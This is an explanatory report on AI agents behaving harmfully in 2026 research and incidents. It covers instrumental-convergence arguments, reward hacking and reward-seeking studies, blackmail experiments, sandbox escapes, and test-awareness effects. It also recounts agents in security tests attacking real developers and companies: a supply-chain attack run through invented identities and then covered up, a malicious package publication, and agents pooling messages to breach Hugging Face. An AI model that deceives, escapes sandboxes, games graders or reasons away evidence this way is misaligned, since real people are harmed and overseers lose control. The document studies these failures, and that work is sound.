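Open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, but not by much. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best of them, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in cybersecurity in October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, had found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If hacking horizons double every 5.7 months, models that are six to seven months behind have a little under half the horizon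 of the best closed ones. Even with a lag of ten months, models about as good at hacking as Claude was in September 2025 were free to download by the summer of 2026.

Epoch AI also tested what GLM-5.3 could do with Firefox fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. For six releases of the browser, the model used such fixes to build attacks that needed only one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 each. A criminal gang could easily afford this and could target users until they updated.

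Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agreed with the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that it is no longer possible to keep offensive hacking ability away from malicious users. This is right about any particular level of ability, but it understates the benefit of delay. If a company restricts its strongest model at first, as Anthropic did with Mythos, defenders can use it for several months to find and repair flaws before attackers can download a similar model. How much that helps depends on how quickly organisations install the repairs, and many of the victims in 2026 had not installed those already available.

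So far, most attackers have not used downloaded models. Cisco Talos, a security research group, collected prompt logs that hackers had left exposed and described the study in *Keep going bro, you've got this*. The hackers mostly used closed models and easily got round the safeguards, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). A stolen API key gives a criminal a better model than any available for download, and somebody else pays for the processors. If AI companies get better at catching these attackers, more of them will probably move to open-weight models, where the companies can't see or stop them.

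## Do agents choose harmful means to harmless goals?

An agent can also do harm that nobody wanted. The village-hall agent, for example, would have used another charity's registration number to get its grant. According to a long-standing argument, almost any capable agent will have reasons to act this way, whatever its goal. A more modest explanation is that developers reward agents for results, and so end up rewarding some bad ways of getting them.

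### Instrumental convergence

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that AI systems with harmless goals could still behave harmfully unless people designed them carefully. He expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", by which he meant that they would be present unless somebody deliberately counteracted them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom refined the idea from 2012 onwards under the name "instrumental convergence". The argument runs roughly like this:

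1. A capable agent chooses actions that raise its chance of reaching its goal.
2. For most goals, money, computing power and access to other systems raise that chance. Staying in operation does too, since an agent that somebody has switched off can do nothing more for its goal.
3. A capable agent will therefore probably seek these things, whatever its goal.
4. People need many of the same resources, and people can switch the agent off.
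5. A capable agent will therefore often have a reason to act against people, even if its goal has nothing to do with them.

Bostrom was thinking of machines far more intelligent than humans. In his example, a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of π still has a reason to gather unlimited resources and remove anyone who might interfere. He also held that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, so people could not count on it to share their goals. From these claims, he suggested that catastrophe was the "default outcome" of building such a machine.

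### Gallow's objection

The weak point is the move from step 2 to step 3. Gallow (2024) points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him with many of his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because trying would take time and might fail. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources on the way to the shop.

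Some people reply that gathering resources would have only very small downsides for a superintelligent machine. Gallow answers that a downside is just something an agent doesn't want. Anyone who says the downsides are small is therefore claiming to know what the machine wants, and Bostrom starts by assuming that we don't.

Gallow then tested step 3 mathematically. He imagined a perfectly rational AI whose desires we know nothing about. Each possible outcome W gets a number D(W) for how much the AI wants it, and these numbers are random and independent of one another. The AI chooses the action A with the highest expected value, where P_A(W) is the probability of outcome W if it takes that action:

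```
value(A) = Σ D(W) · P_A(W)
```

If there are only two options, the AI is equally likely to prefer either one, however much they differ. Without knowing its desires, we have no reason to expect it to take over a data centre rather than leave it alone.

With three or more options, some become more likely than others. If the random desires follow a bell curve, the spread of an action's possible values is proportional to

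```
√( Σ P_A(W)² )
```

The spread in an action's possible value is 1 if its outcome is certain and 1/2 if it has four equally likely outcomes. An action with a wider spread is more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. For example, if two actions have certain outcomes and a third has four equally likely ones, the third is best about 28% of the time and each of the others about 36%. The AI is therefore slightly more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance.

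Gallow found two other biases. The AI tends to keep its desires as they are, which Bostrom had predicted, and it tends to prefer choices that give it more choices later. Suppose one door leads to a single outcome and a second leads to a room with three others to choose from. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the AI's favourite, it takes the second door 75% of the time.

The AI's preference for having choices later resembles power-seeking, but power also makes the future less predictable, and the AI tends to avoid unpredictable actions. In an online discussion of the paper, Gallow wrote that he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision. He found no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources.

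Other philosophers have criticized different parts of the argument. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that a rational agent need not preserve its goals. If they are right, this would remove one of the biases Gallow accepted. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom also needs to explain what it means for something to "promote" a goal.

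Gallow's result is a good reason not to assume that rationality alone leads to catastrophe. It is less reassuring about language-model agents, because their goals are not random. People ask them to run a business for a year or break into a company's network, and money or access helps with both. Training largely determines whether such an agent holds back from taking more than it should. An agent on a short task has little use for a data centre, but it may still face an obstacle that a lie or a stolen password would remove. Gallow concluded that understanding the dangers of AI takes less speculation and more "careful empirical work".

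### How rewarding results can teach cheating

Developers train agents on practice tasks. The model attempts each task many times, a program called a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more common. If the grader checks only the result, it rewards any method that passes, including reward hacking.

Suppose a model's honest attempts at programming tasks succeed 20% of the time. In 1% of attempts, it instead edits the test that checks its program, and this always works. Cheating then makes up almost 5% of the successful attempts. If the developer repeatedly trains the model to imitate its successes, and the model gets no better at honest work, cheating makes up 20% of attempts after two rounds of training and 56% after three. This can happen even if the model doesn't want power or understand what a reward is.

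The same process rewards persistence, since an agent that gives up scores nothing. This probably helped fix the aimlessness of the 2023 agents, and users usually want agents to persist. But an agent that has learned to treat every failure as a problem to work around may treat a locked file or a forbidden website the same way.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found this kind of behaviour in current models. It put five leading models through 475 runs each, and all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Some looked up answers online, and some targeted systems unrelated to the task. One test had no solution because AISI had set it up wrongly. The model taking it kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's own evaluation systems.

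The more capable models in these tests did not cheat more often than the others. AISI concluded that cheating depends more on how developers train a model than on how capable it is. This favours the explanation from training over a strong version of instrumental convergence, in which better planners should find more reasons to break rules. But five models are too few to settle this, and AISI warned that a more capable model could find unforeseen ways to cheat.

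### Does the model learn tricks, or learn to please the grader?

A model that cheats in training may have learned only a few particular tricks, or it may have learned a general habit of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this habit "reward-seeking" in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and an obedient one behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

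To tell them apart, the researchers changed what a model believed about its grader. They described two imaginary worlds. In the first, OpenAI's grader preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite style. In the second, the preferences were swapped. A language model expanded each description into thousands of fake memos, articles and transcripts. The researchers then trained a separate copy of the model under test on each world's documents and gave both copies the same programming tasks.

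The measure is the difference in how often the two copies use a style f, such as double quotation marks:

```
gap = R(grader wants f, leadership wants the opposite)
    − R(grader wants the opposite, leadership wants f)
```

R is the share of programs written in style f. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The fake documents described only what the grader and the leadership preferred, not how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. When Højmark and colleagues tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, it usually identified that party. It did worst with a model trained to please users.

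They then applied it to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model, from early to late in a single training run for capabilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the later versions sided more with the grader, whether it conflicted with the users, the leadership or an invented European law. The versions differed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

Preferences about quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. In this test, a supervisor makes the model promise not to use a certain file-editing tool, and the model can complete its programming task only by breaking the promise. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. These are the shares of runs in which the model broke its promise:

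| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. A second test, in which the model had to falsify official reports to succeed, showed the same pattern.

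The 9% is somewhat reassuring, since it suggests that a grader that reliably rewards honesty gets honest behaviour. But the leadership's wish for honesty did little to restrain the late version when the grader favoured something else, so the late version might not stay honest where it expects no grader.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained on programming tasks until they learned to edit the tests. On a question of programming style unrelated to editing tests, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. Learning to cheat can therefore make a model more reward-seeking in general, though the size of the effect differed greatly between these two models.

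The o3 results come from one training run of one model, which had not had the safety training companies give models before release, and the programming tasks were fairly short. The method also needed a lot of adjustment, so a result of zero on another model might mean only that the fake documents had not changed that model's beliefs. Still, this is the most direct evidence so far that training for results can make a model's honesty depend on whether it expects honesty to score well.

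### The blackmail experiments

In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments on 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. In the best-known experiment, the model handles email for a fictional company and has an ordinary business goal. It reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to replace the model that afternoon. The model could blackmail the executive by email, though nobody suggests this.

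In the main version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The researchers varied whether the model was threatened with replacement and whether its goal conflicted with the company's new direction. Either condition was enough to make some models act harmfully. When both were absent, the models almost never did. Direct instructions not to do such things reduced the harmful behaviour but did not eliminate it.

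These results look like instrumental convergence on a small scale, since the models acted to stay in operation or to protect their goals. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning", not confusion. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) uses that passage as a sample text. Anthropic's wording suggests a settled character behind the behaviour, which a few emails in a made-up scenario can't establish. Anthropic also wrote that it knew of no such case in real use at the time.

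Critics objected that the scenarios were contrived. The inbox contained little except a threat, a secret and a deadline, and the model had few options besides failing or doing harm. A model trained on many thrillers might continue the plot it was given, much as ChaosGPT acted out the villainous role its user had described.

Anthropic's researchers accepted that the set-up was artificial, and that real workplaces offer more options and place such details among thousands of others. But they argued that the cause was unlikely to be a quirk of one company's training, because models from competing companies had behaved in similar ways. Many models also wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was wrong before going ahead with it. The researchers wanted to find such failures before agents got access to real company email.

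One result counts against the idea that the models were only playing along with a story. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, but in only 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was probably in a test. We would expect the opposite if it had been acting out an obvious fiction. However, the researchers did not control which runs fell into which group, so other differences between the runs could explain part of the gap.

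The high rates show that models which normally refuse harmful requests could choose a similar harm themselves when it served their goal. These rates do not measure how often office agents will blackmail people.

In July 2026, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during one of AISI's tests. No one had told the agent to deceive anybody, as *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* points out. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation as a simulation. In the simulations, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were not real people, and gave invalid reasons for this. It also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people.

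The researchers then edited the summary of earlier events that the model received to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the rate of attacks did not fall. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less prominently.

If a model concludes that a scene is simulated because that conclusion lets it finish the task, its stated belief does little to excuse its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in simulations as important evidence, even when the model has written that nothing is real. This weakens the objection to the blackmail experiments, but it does not make the blackmail rates they measured more realistic.

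### From 39% to 3.1%

Newer models do much better on at least one test of this kind. Anthropic puts its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and gives them tasks, most of which they can't solve without escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of more than 1,800 scenarios. The figure was 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, which came out in November 2026. For two smaller models, it was 3.3% (Opus 5.5) and 5.1% (Sonnet 5.5).

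Mythos 5.2 is also Anthropic's most capable model for cybersecurity work, so its lower rate probably does not come from being worse at escaping. If the lower rate reflects a real change in behaviour, developers can greatly reduce the use of harmful means within a few months, even as their models become more capable. This is consistent with Omohundro's definition of a drive, since he expected drives to appear only where nobody counteracted them.

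Even at a rate of 3.1%, about three in every 100 agents with an incentive to use harmful means would try them. But most ordinary tasks offer no such incentive, and a well-built sandbox would stop many of the attempts.

### When the model suspects a test

The drop is harder to interpret because Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of test cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of its conduct).

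A little algebra shows why this matters. Let w be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, a its rate of misconduct in those runs, and b its rate in the others. The test measures the overall rate m:

```
m = w·a + (1 − w)·b
```

Developers mostly want to know b, the rate of misbehaviour when the model doesn't suspect a test, because it should be closer to the model's behaviour in real use. Suppose that the overall rate, m, is 3.1% and that the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, w, is 96%. If suspicion makes no difference, b is also 3.1%. If the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, b is 0.031/0.04, or about 78%. If it misbehaves only when it suspects a test, b is zero. The 3.1% and 96% come from different tests, so these results are not estimates for Mythos 5.2. They show how little an average can reveal about b when the model suspects a test nearly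 every time.

A model can also consider a possibility without acting on it. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal state to estimate how often awareness of a test shapes what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports estimates of 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In it, cheema criticises Anthropic for publishing little or nothing about whether this awareness made the models' behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

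In the audits, test awareness shaped the choices of Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 about equally often, yet in the sandbox Opus 5.5 broke out in 3.3% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 21%. How often a model acts on its suspicions can't explain the whole difference, which suggests that the improvement in the sandbox is partly real. But the audits and the sandbox used different scenarios, and suspicion might have led one model to behave better and the other worse.

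Models can behave better or worse when they suspect a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed less when it suspected one, while Mythos 5 used the idea of a simulation to justify attacking. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often "metagame", or reason about how they are being tested or scored. To the company's surprise, these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI suggests this is partly because a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks the test is for. A reward-seeking model might show restraint if the test seems to be about ethics, but break in wherever it can if the test seems to be about hacking.

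More realistic tests help only for a while, because each generation of models gets better at noticing fake data and suspicious obstacles. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. This makes w itself uncertain. Reading a model's chain of thought does not reliably solve the problem either, because some models in AISI's cheating tests wrote almost no reasoning at the step where they cheated.

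Tests are still useful for comparing models. OpenAI found that models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use, even though the scores did not match the real rates. So the fall from 39% for Mythos 5 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 is evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves better, but weaker evidence that it will misbehave 3.1% of the time.

Records of ordinary work avoid much of this uncertainty. In its monitoring of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses. The model took these actions to complete the user's task, not to pursue an independent goal, as we would expect if training for results were the cause. The rate is much lower than the 21% in the sandbox, but it is measured per response, not per task. An agent that produces 50 responses per task could take an unwanted action in up to one task in 200. Most of the tasks also gave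 the model no reason to break a rule, so the rate may be much higher on tasks where a rule prevented the model from finishing.

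## What did single agents do to real targets in 2026?

In 2026, agents taking security tests attacked real people and companies without being told to. AISI and Anthropic were measuring how well models could hack, and had given each agent a fictional target. When the agents got stuck, some looked on the real internet for another way to make progress.

### The agent and the software project

AISI was testing seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to find a protected piece of data. It had deliberately connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools, and had turned off the filters that normally stop models from hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July:

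| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 failed to get the data from the simulated network and turned to a public software project on GitHub. The project's maintainers, who decide which changes go into the software, had no connection to the test, as The Record reported. The agent tried to get malicious code into the project, which it divided into several subtasks:

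1. research the maintainers
2. create GitHub accounts under invented identities
3. submit the malicious code as a proposed change
4. use the invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it
5. send people messages and files, so that they or their AI coding assistants would run malicious code

Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the proposed change contained malware, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The agent denied wrongdoing. It then replaced the malicious code with a new version and publicly claimed to have fixed an accidental mistake, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It also used another account to discredit Demir, edited its earlier activity to look harmless, and considered starting again under a new identity.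 The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

The agent responded to the setback by creating new subtasks, as the village-hall agent did when its form was rejected. This time a person had recognised the attack, so the new subtasks were to cover it up and make him look unreliable.

AISI did not notice what the agents were doing until the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Nobody had built monitoring of the agents as they worked, so for three days the main defence was the caution of the people the agents targeted. AISI acknowledged that the agents had come close to succeeding in several cases.

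One agent also left public messages on GitHub for other agents working on the same challenge. The messages offered to collaborate and explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used these. Although AISI had started the runs separately, the messages passed information to later runs outside the scaffold's control. The nine Mythos 5 runs were therefore not nine independent decisions to misbehave, and later agents could continue an agent's work after it was stopped.

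### From a package name to a phone number

After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

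All six runs were capture-the-flag tasks built by an outside company, Irregular. In these tasks, the agent must break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of data (the flag). Claude's prompts described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left internet access enabled.

The agent in one run, also using Mythos 5, had to break into a fictional company. It found instructions telling the company's staff to install a certain software package from PyPI, the public registry where programmers publish software written in Python. No package of that name existed. The agent decided to publish a malicious one and wait for the company to install it. Each step then turned out to need another:

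```
break into the fictional company
  <- publish a package under the name its staff will install
    <- open an account on the registry
      <- get an email address
        <- get a phone number
          <- get money to pay for the number
```

Anthropic later published a timeline of the run's 1,881 actions. The agent had settled on its plan by about action 70. It tried email providers until about action 300, then looked for a phone number until about action 560. During that search it briefly tried to get money, using credentials for payment services and looking for cryptocurrency, but failed. It eventually found a free email provider that the registry accepted, opened an account and published the package around action 1,400.

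The registry removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its login details, and the agent, which had not known the company existed, used them to get into the company's live database.

Money, a phone number and an email address were instrumental goals that nobody had given the agent. It looked for just enough money to buy a phone number, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it tried again once it had an email address. This fits Gallow's argument better than Bostrom's, since the agent pursued the resources its next step required and did not stockpile them.

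### What the models did when the targets looked real

Claude Opus 4.7 was responsible for four of the six runs. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it took about 1,800 actions against its fictional target without finding the flag. It then discovered a real company with almost the same name as the target. It wrote that the company's website was real, but assumed that the site was part of the exercise. It downloaded the users' email addresses, read private data and deleted an account. In all four runs, the model recognised that the company was real and carried on.

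Mythos 5 considered early on that it might be using the real internet, and wrote that publishing the package there would be "NOT okay". It then wrongly concluded that everything was simulated. Its reasons included the 2026 date on the computers and some genuine security certificates that it did not recognise.

The third model was one Anthropic used only for internal research. Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours, so the model scanned roughly 9,000 other addresses. It classified nearby computers as other competitors' targets in the exercise and broke into one belonging to an unrelated company. When it later recognised the company's name, it labelled the company out of bounds and stopped.

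In July, Anthropic noted that only its newest model had stopped, and that this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better. It warned against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases, and its later experiments justified the warning. When researchers replayed the run from the moment the model recognised the company, it stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of replays. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, the model might have continued indefinitely.

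In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command did not work, and it tried seven more times during the run. Between attempts, it broke into a stranger's computer and read someone's personal information. The first review had missed this run, and Anthropic found it while collecting records for outside investigators, according to SecurityWeek. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

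### Did the agents know?

When Anthropic's researchers paused Opus 4.7's run at various points and asked whether the company was real, it answered yes 89% of the time. It also answered 75% of the time that it had permission to access the system. But when they asked who had given that permission, it always answered that the permission did not cover a real company's system.

The researchers then changed what the model saw and let it continue. It targeted the real company in 69% of unmodified replays and in 67% of those with an added record showing that the business had existed for years. A notice on the company's system forbidding access lowered the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read data. A direct note from the operator lowered the rate to zero. Opus 4.7 had therefore identified the target as real but had not checked whether it was allowed to attack it.

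Mythos 5 is harder to interpret because it kept writing that nothing was real. Anthropic tested this by showing fresh copies of the model each piece of information from the run separately. The copies rated 79% of the pieces as probably coming from real systems, while the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way during the run. The model could therefore recognise the signs, but it read them differently once its plan depended on them being false.

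The agent's answers also changed during the run. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in almost 90% of its answers that its actions could affect the real world. By the time it published the package, it almost never did, even though the signs that the internet was real had accumulated. It was also twice as likely to admit possible harm when the researchers described its answer as a private note (27% against 13%).

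What Mythos 5 said about the target had little influence on what it did. When it was about to choose its plan, stronger evidence of a real target raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. A single line stating unambiguously that it had reached a live computer on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by that route in every replay, though in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish instead.

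These experiments suggest that Mythos 5 usually interpreted evidence in whichever way let it continue, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning. They do not show that the model was lying. Anthropic found no sign in its written reasoning that it was aware of being dishonest. Tools for reading the model's internal state picked up some doubts that it had not written down, but Anthropic considers these tools too unreliable to settle whether it was lying.

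Simulations of the AISI case support the same conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues edited the model's summary to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was real. Once there were about four, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would do real harm and was out of scope, but it still attacked in every run even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

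The reasons Mythos 5 gave were often poor. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, and Mythos 5 often concluded from this that the maintainer was an AI agent, though a human programmer who uses the assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary confusion would probably have produced some mistakes in the other direction.

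The position of the information may partly explain why one line stopped Mythos 5 in Anthropic's experiment when 16 additions failed in AISI's. Anthropic also reminded the model which systems it was allowed to touch. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between. AISI had put its additions in a summary, and the model could then work for up to 50 turns. An agent on a long task may therefore need repeated reminders of its limits, because its own recent activity can outweigh a warning it has already read.

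### Open internet, impossible tasks and persistence

The incidents could not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet. In a similar case with the same contractor, OpenAI's models broke into a real website that shared its name with a fictional company, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The same set-up mistake thus led to similar attacks by two companies' models. But the open connection explains only how the agents reached the targets, not why they attacked them.

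The agents also ran without the filters that Anthropic uses on its publicly available models. Anthropic found that those filters would have blocked all three of its original incidents almost immediately, partly because the prompts described a hacking exercise, which the filters block anyway. The filters still flagged more than 40% of each agent's turns when applied only to its actions, so they would probably have caught much of this behaviour even after a more innocent prompt.

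Another safeguard, an Anthropic model that reads transcripts afterwards and looks for sabotage or recklessness, did worse. Written reasoning is supposed to help people supervise agents, but Mythos 5's reasoning led the model to treat everything in the package incident as simulated, so it flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the model flagged about 50%.

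Difficult or impossible tasks were a more direct cause. In some AISI runs, a faulty prompt made the agent believe that no permitted solution existed. In Anthropic's cases, the agents had lost their target or could not find the flag. When researchers told the internal research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it ended the task within four turns of losing its target in every replay. However, AISI's agents sometimes attacked real people even when they had all the instructions needed to solve the task as intended.

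Anthropic's rate was six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about one in five of its AISI runs. The rates may differ so much partly because most of Anthropic's runs probably had no obstacle that gave the model a reason to leave the exercise. Many also used other models. Neither rate is a good estimate for ordinary office work, where few tasks begin with an instruction to break into a system.

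The remaining explanation is training, which rewards persistence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests that practice tasks vulnerable to reward hacking, or impossible without it, contributed to the incidents. Many practice tasks also take place in simulations. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest actions by saying, correctly, that a website was fake. A model that learns this excuse in training may use it again when the website is real.

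Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained on some tasks that it could not legitimately finish, and it earned a reward on them only by accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version because employees found it much more usable and safety tests showed only a small difference between the two. Anthropic now calls that decision a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained on more of these tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning (where 1 is best), while Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. Anthropic still has not found a single root cause.

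Comparisons with other models also suggest that training matters. Anthropic built a simulated version of the incidents, using tasks with no permitted solution, and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33%, Opus 5 in 31% and Sonnet 5 in 12%. The program running the simulation tried to provoke bad behaviour, and models acted harmfully only after correctly concluding that something was fake. The differences between models are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves.

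Replays of the AISI attack gave a similar result. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Mythos 5 was unusually bad, but six of the seven models in the main comparison by Järviniemi and colleagues showed the same gap between what they said about harm and what they did.

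### Operational failure or deception?

In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, blaming the faulty set-up more than the model's conduct. It reasoned that Claude had attacked real systems because Claude believed they were simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew that argument and admitted that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. It now calls the behaviour misaligned and faults Claude for recklessness as well as biased reasoning.

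Anthropic still stands by its other main finding, that no model pursued a goal of its own. Every agent was still trying to solve the exercise it had been given. AISI also concluded that its agents acted to complete their task, but it described the worst case as goal-directed deception of a kind that had been largely theoretical until recently. Both descriptions can be true, because an agent can deceive people to finish a task that someone else gave it.

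The AISI case was still worse in one respect, because Mythos 5 tried to hide what it had done and to coordinate with others. No agent did either in Anthropic's incidents. One likely reason is that the package registry accepted uploads automatically, while the agent at AISI had to persuade the software project's human maintainer. The same willingness to get round obstacles would then lead to deception whenever the obstacle was a person. According to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026), Anthropic called the model's behaviour severe in its own analysis.

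These are the clearest real examples so far of agents adopting harmful objectives as a means to a harmless end. The internal research model dropped the harmful means when the task changed to let it quit. Mythos 5 is a less certain case, because it sometimes continued even after reading that the attack was out of bounds. But nothing in either investigation suggests it wanted to harm the maintainer or the security company for any reason beyond completing its task.

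Anthropic and AISI each arranged for METR to review their incidents independently. Anthropic is giving METR wide access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks, and AISI is sharing its transcripts. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that METR's November report on Anthropic was separate from the incident investigation and covered how much AI is speeding up the company's research. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published either review. Until it does, most of the evidence about what the agents knew comes from Anthropic, which trained them, and AISI, which ran one of the tests. Outsiders can check part of that evidence because Anthropic has released the transcript of the package incident.

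## What happened when over a thousand agents pooled their work?

At AISI, agents had left messages on GitHub that later agents found and used. At OpenAI, agents did the same on a much larger scale that month. The company had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

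Two detailed accounts of the incident appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published a technical report with a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, published an independent investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July and worked from the agents' messages and chains of thought.

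### From a missing file to a message board

According to OpenAI's technical report, the message board began during training. On 12 May, an agent needed a file of protein data that it could not reach. OpenAI's agents installed software from a shared internal service, and this agent realised that it could leave notes there. It left one asking anyone who found the file to upload it. The next day, other agents started finding such notes and adding their own. By 26 May, some agents had used advice from the board to reach the internet, even though OpenAI had blocked their access.

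OpenAI had several chances to stop this before July. One of its teams noticed both the board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test whose agents were using the board, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, heavy use by the agents crashed the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it, unintentionally erasing the board, but the people leading the response still did not realise how much the agents had communicated. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to these failures.

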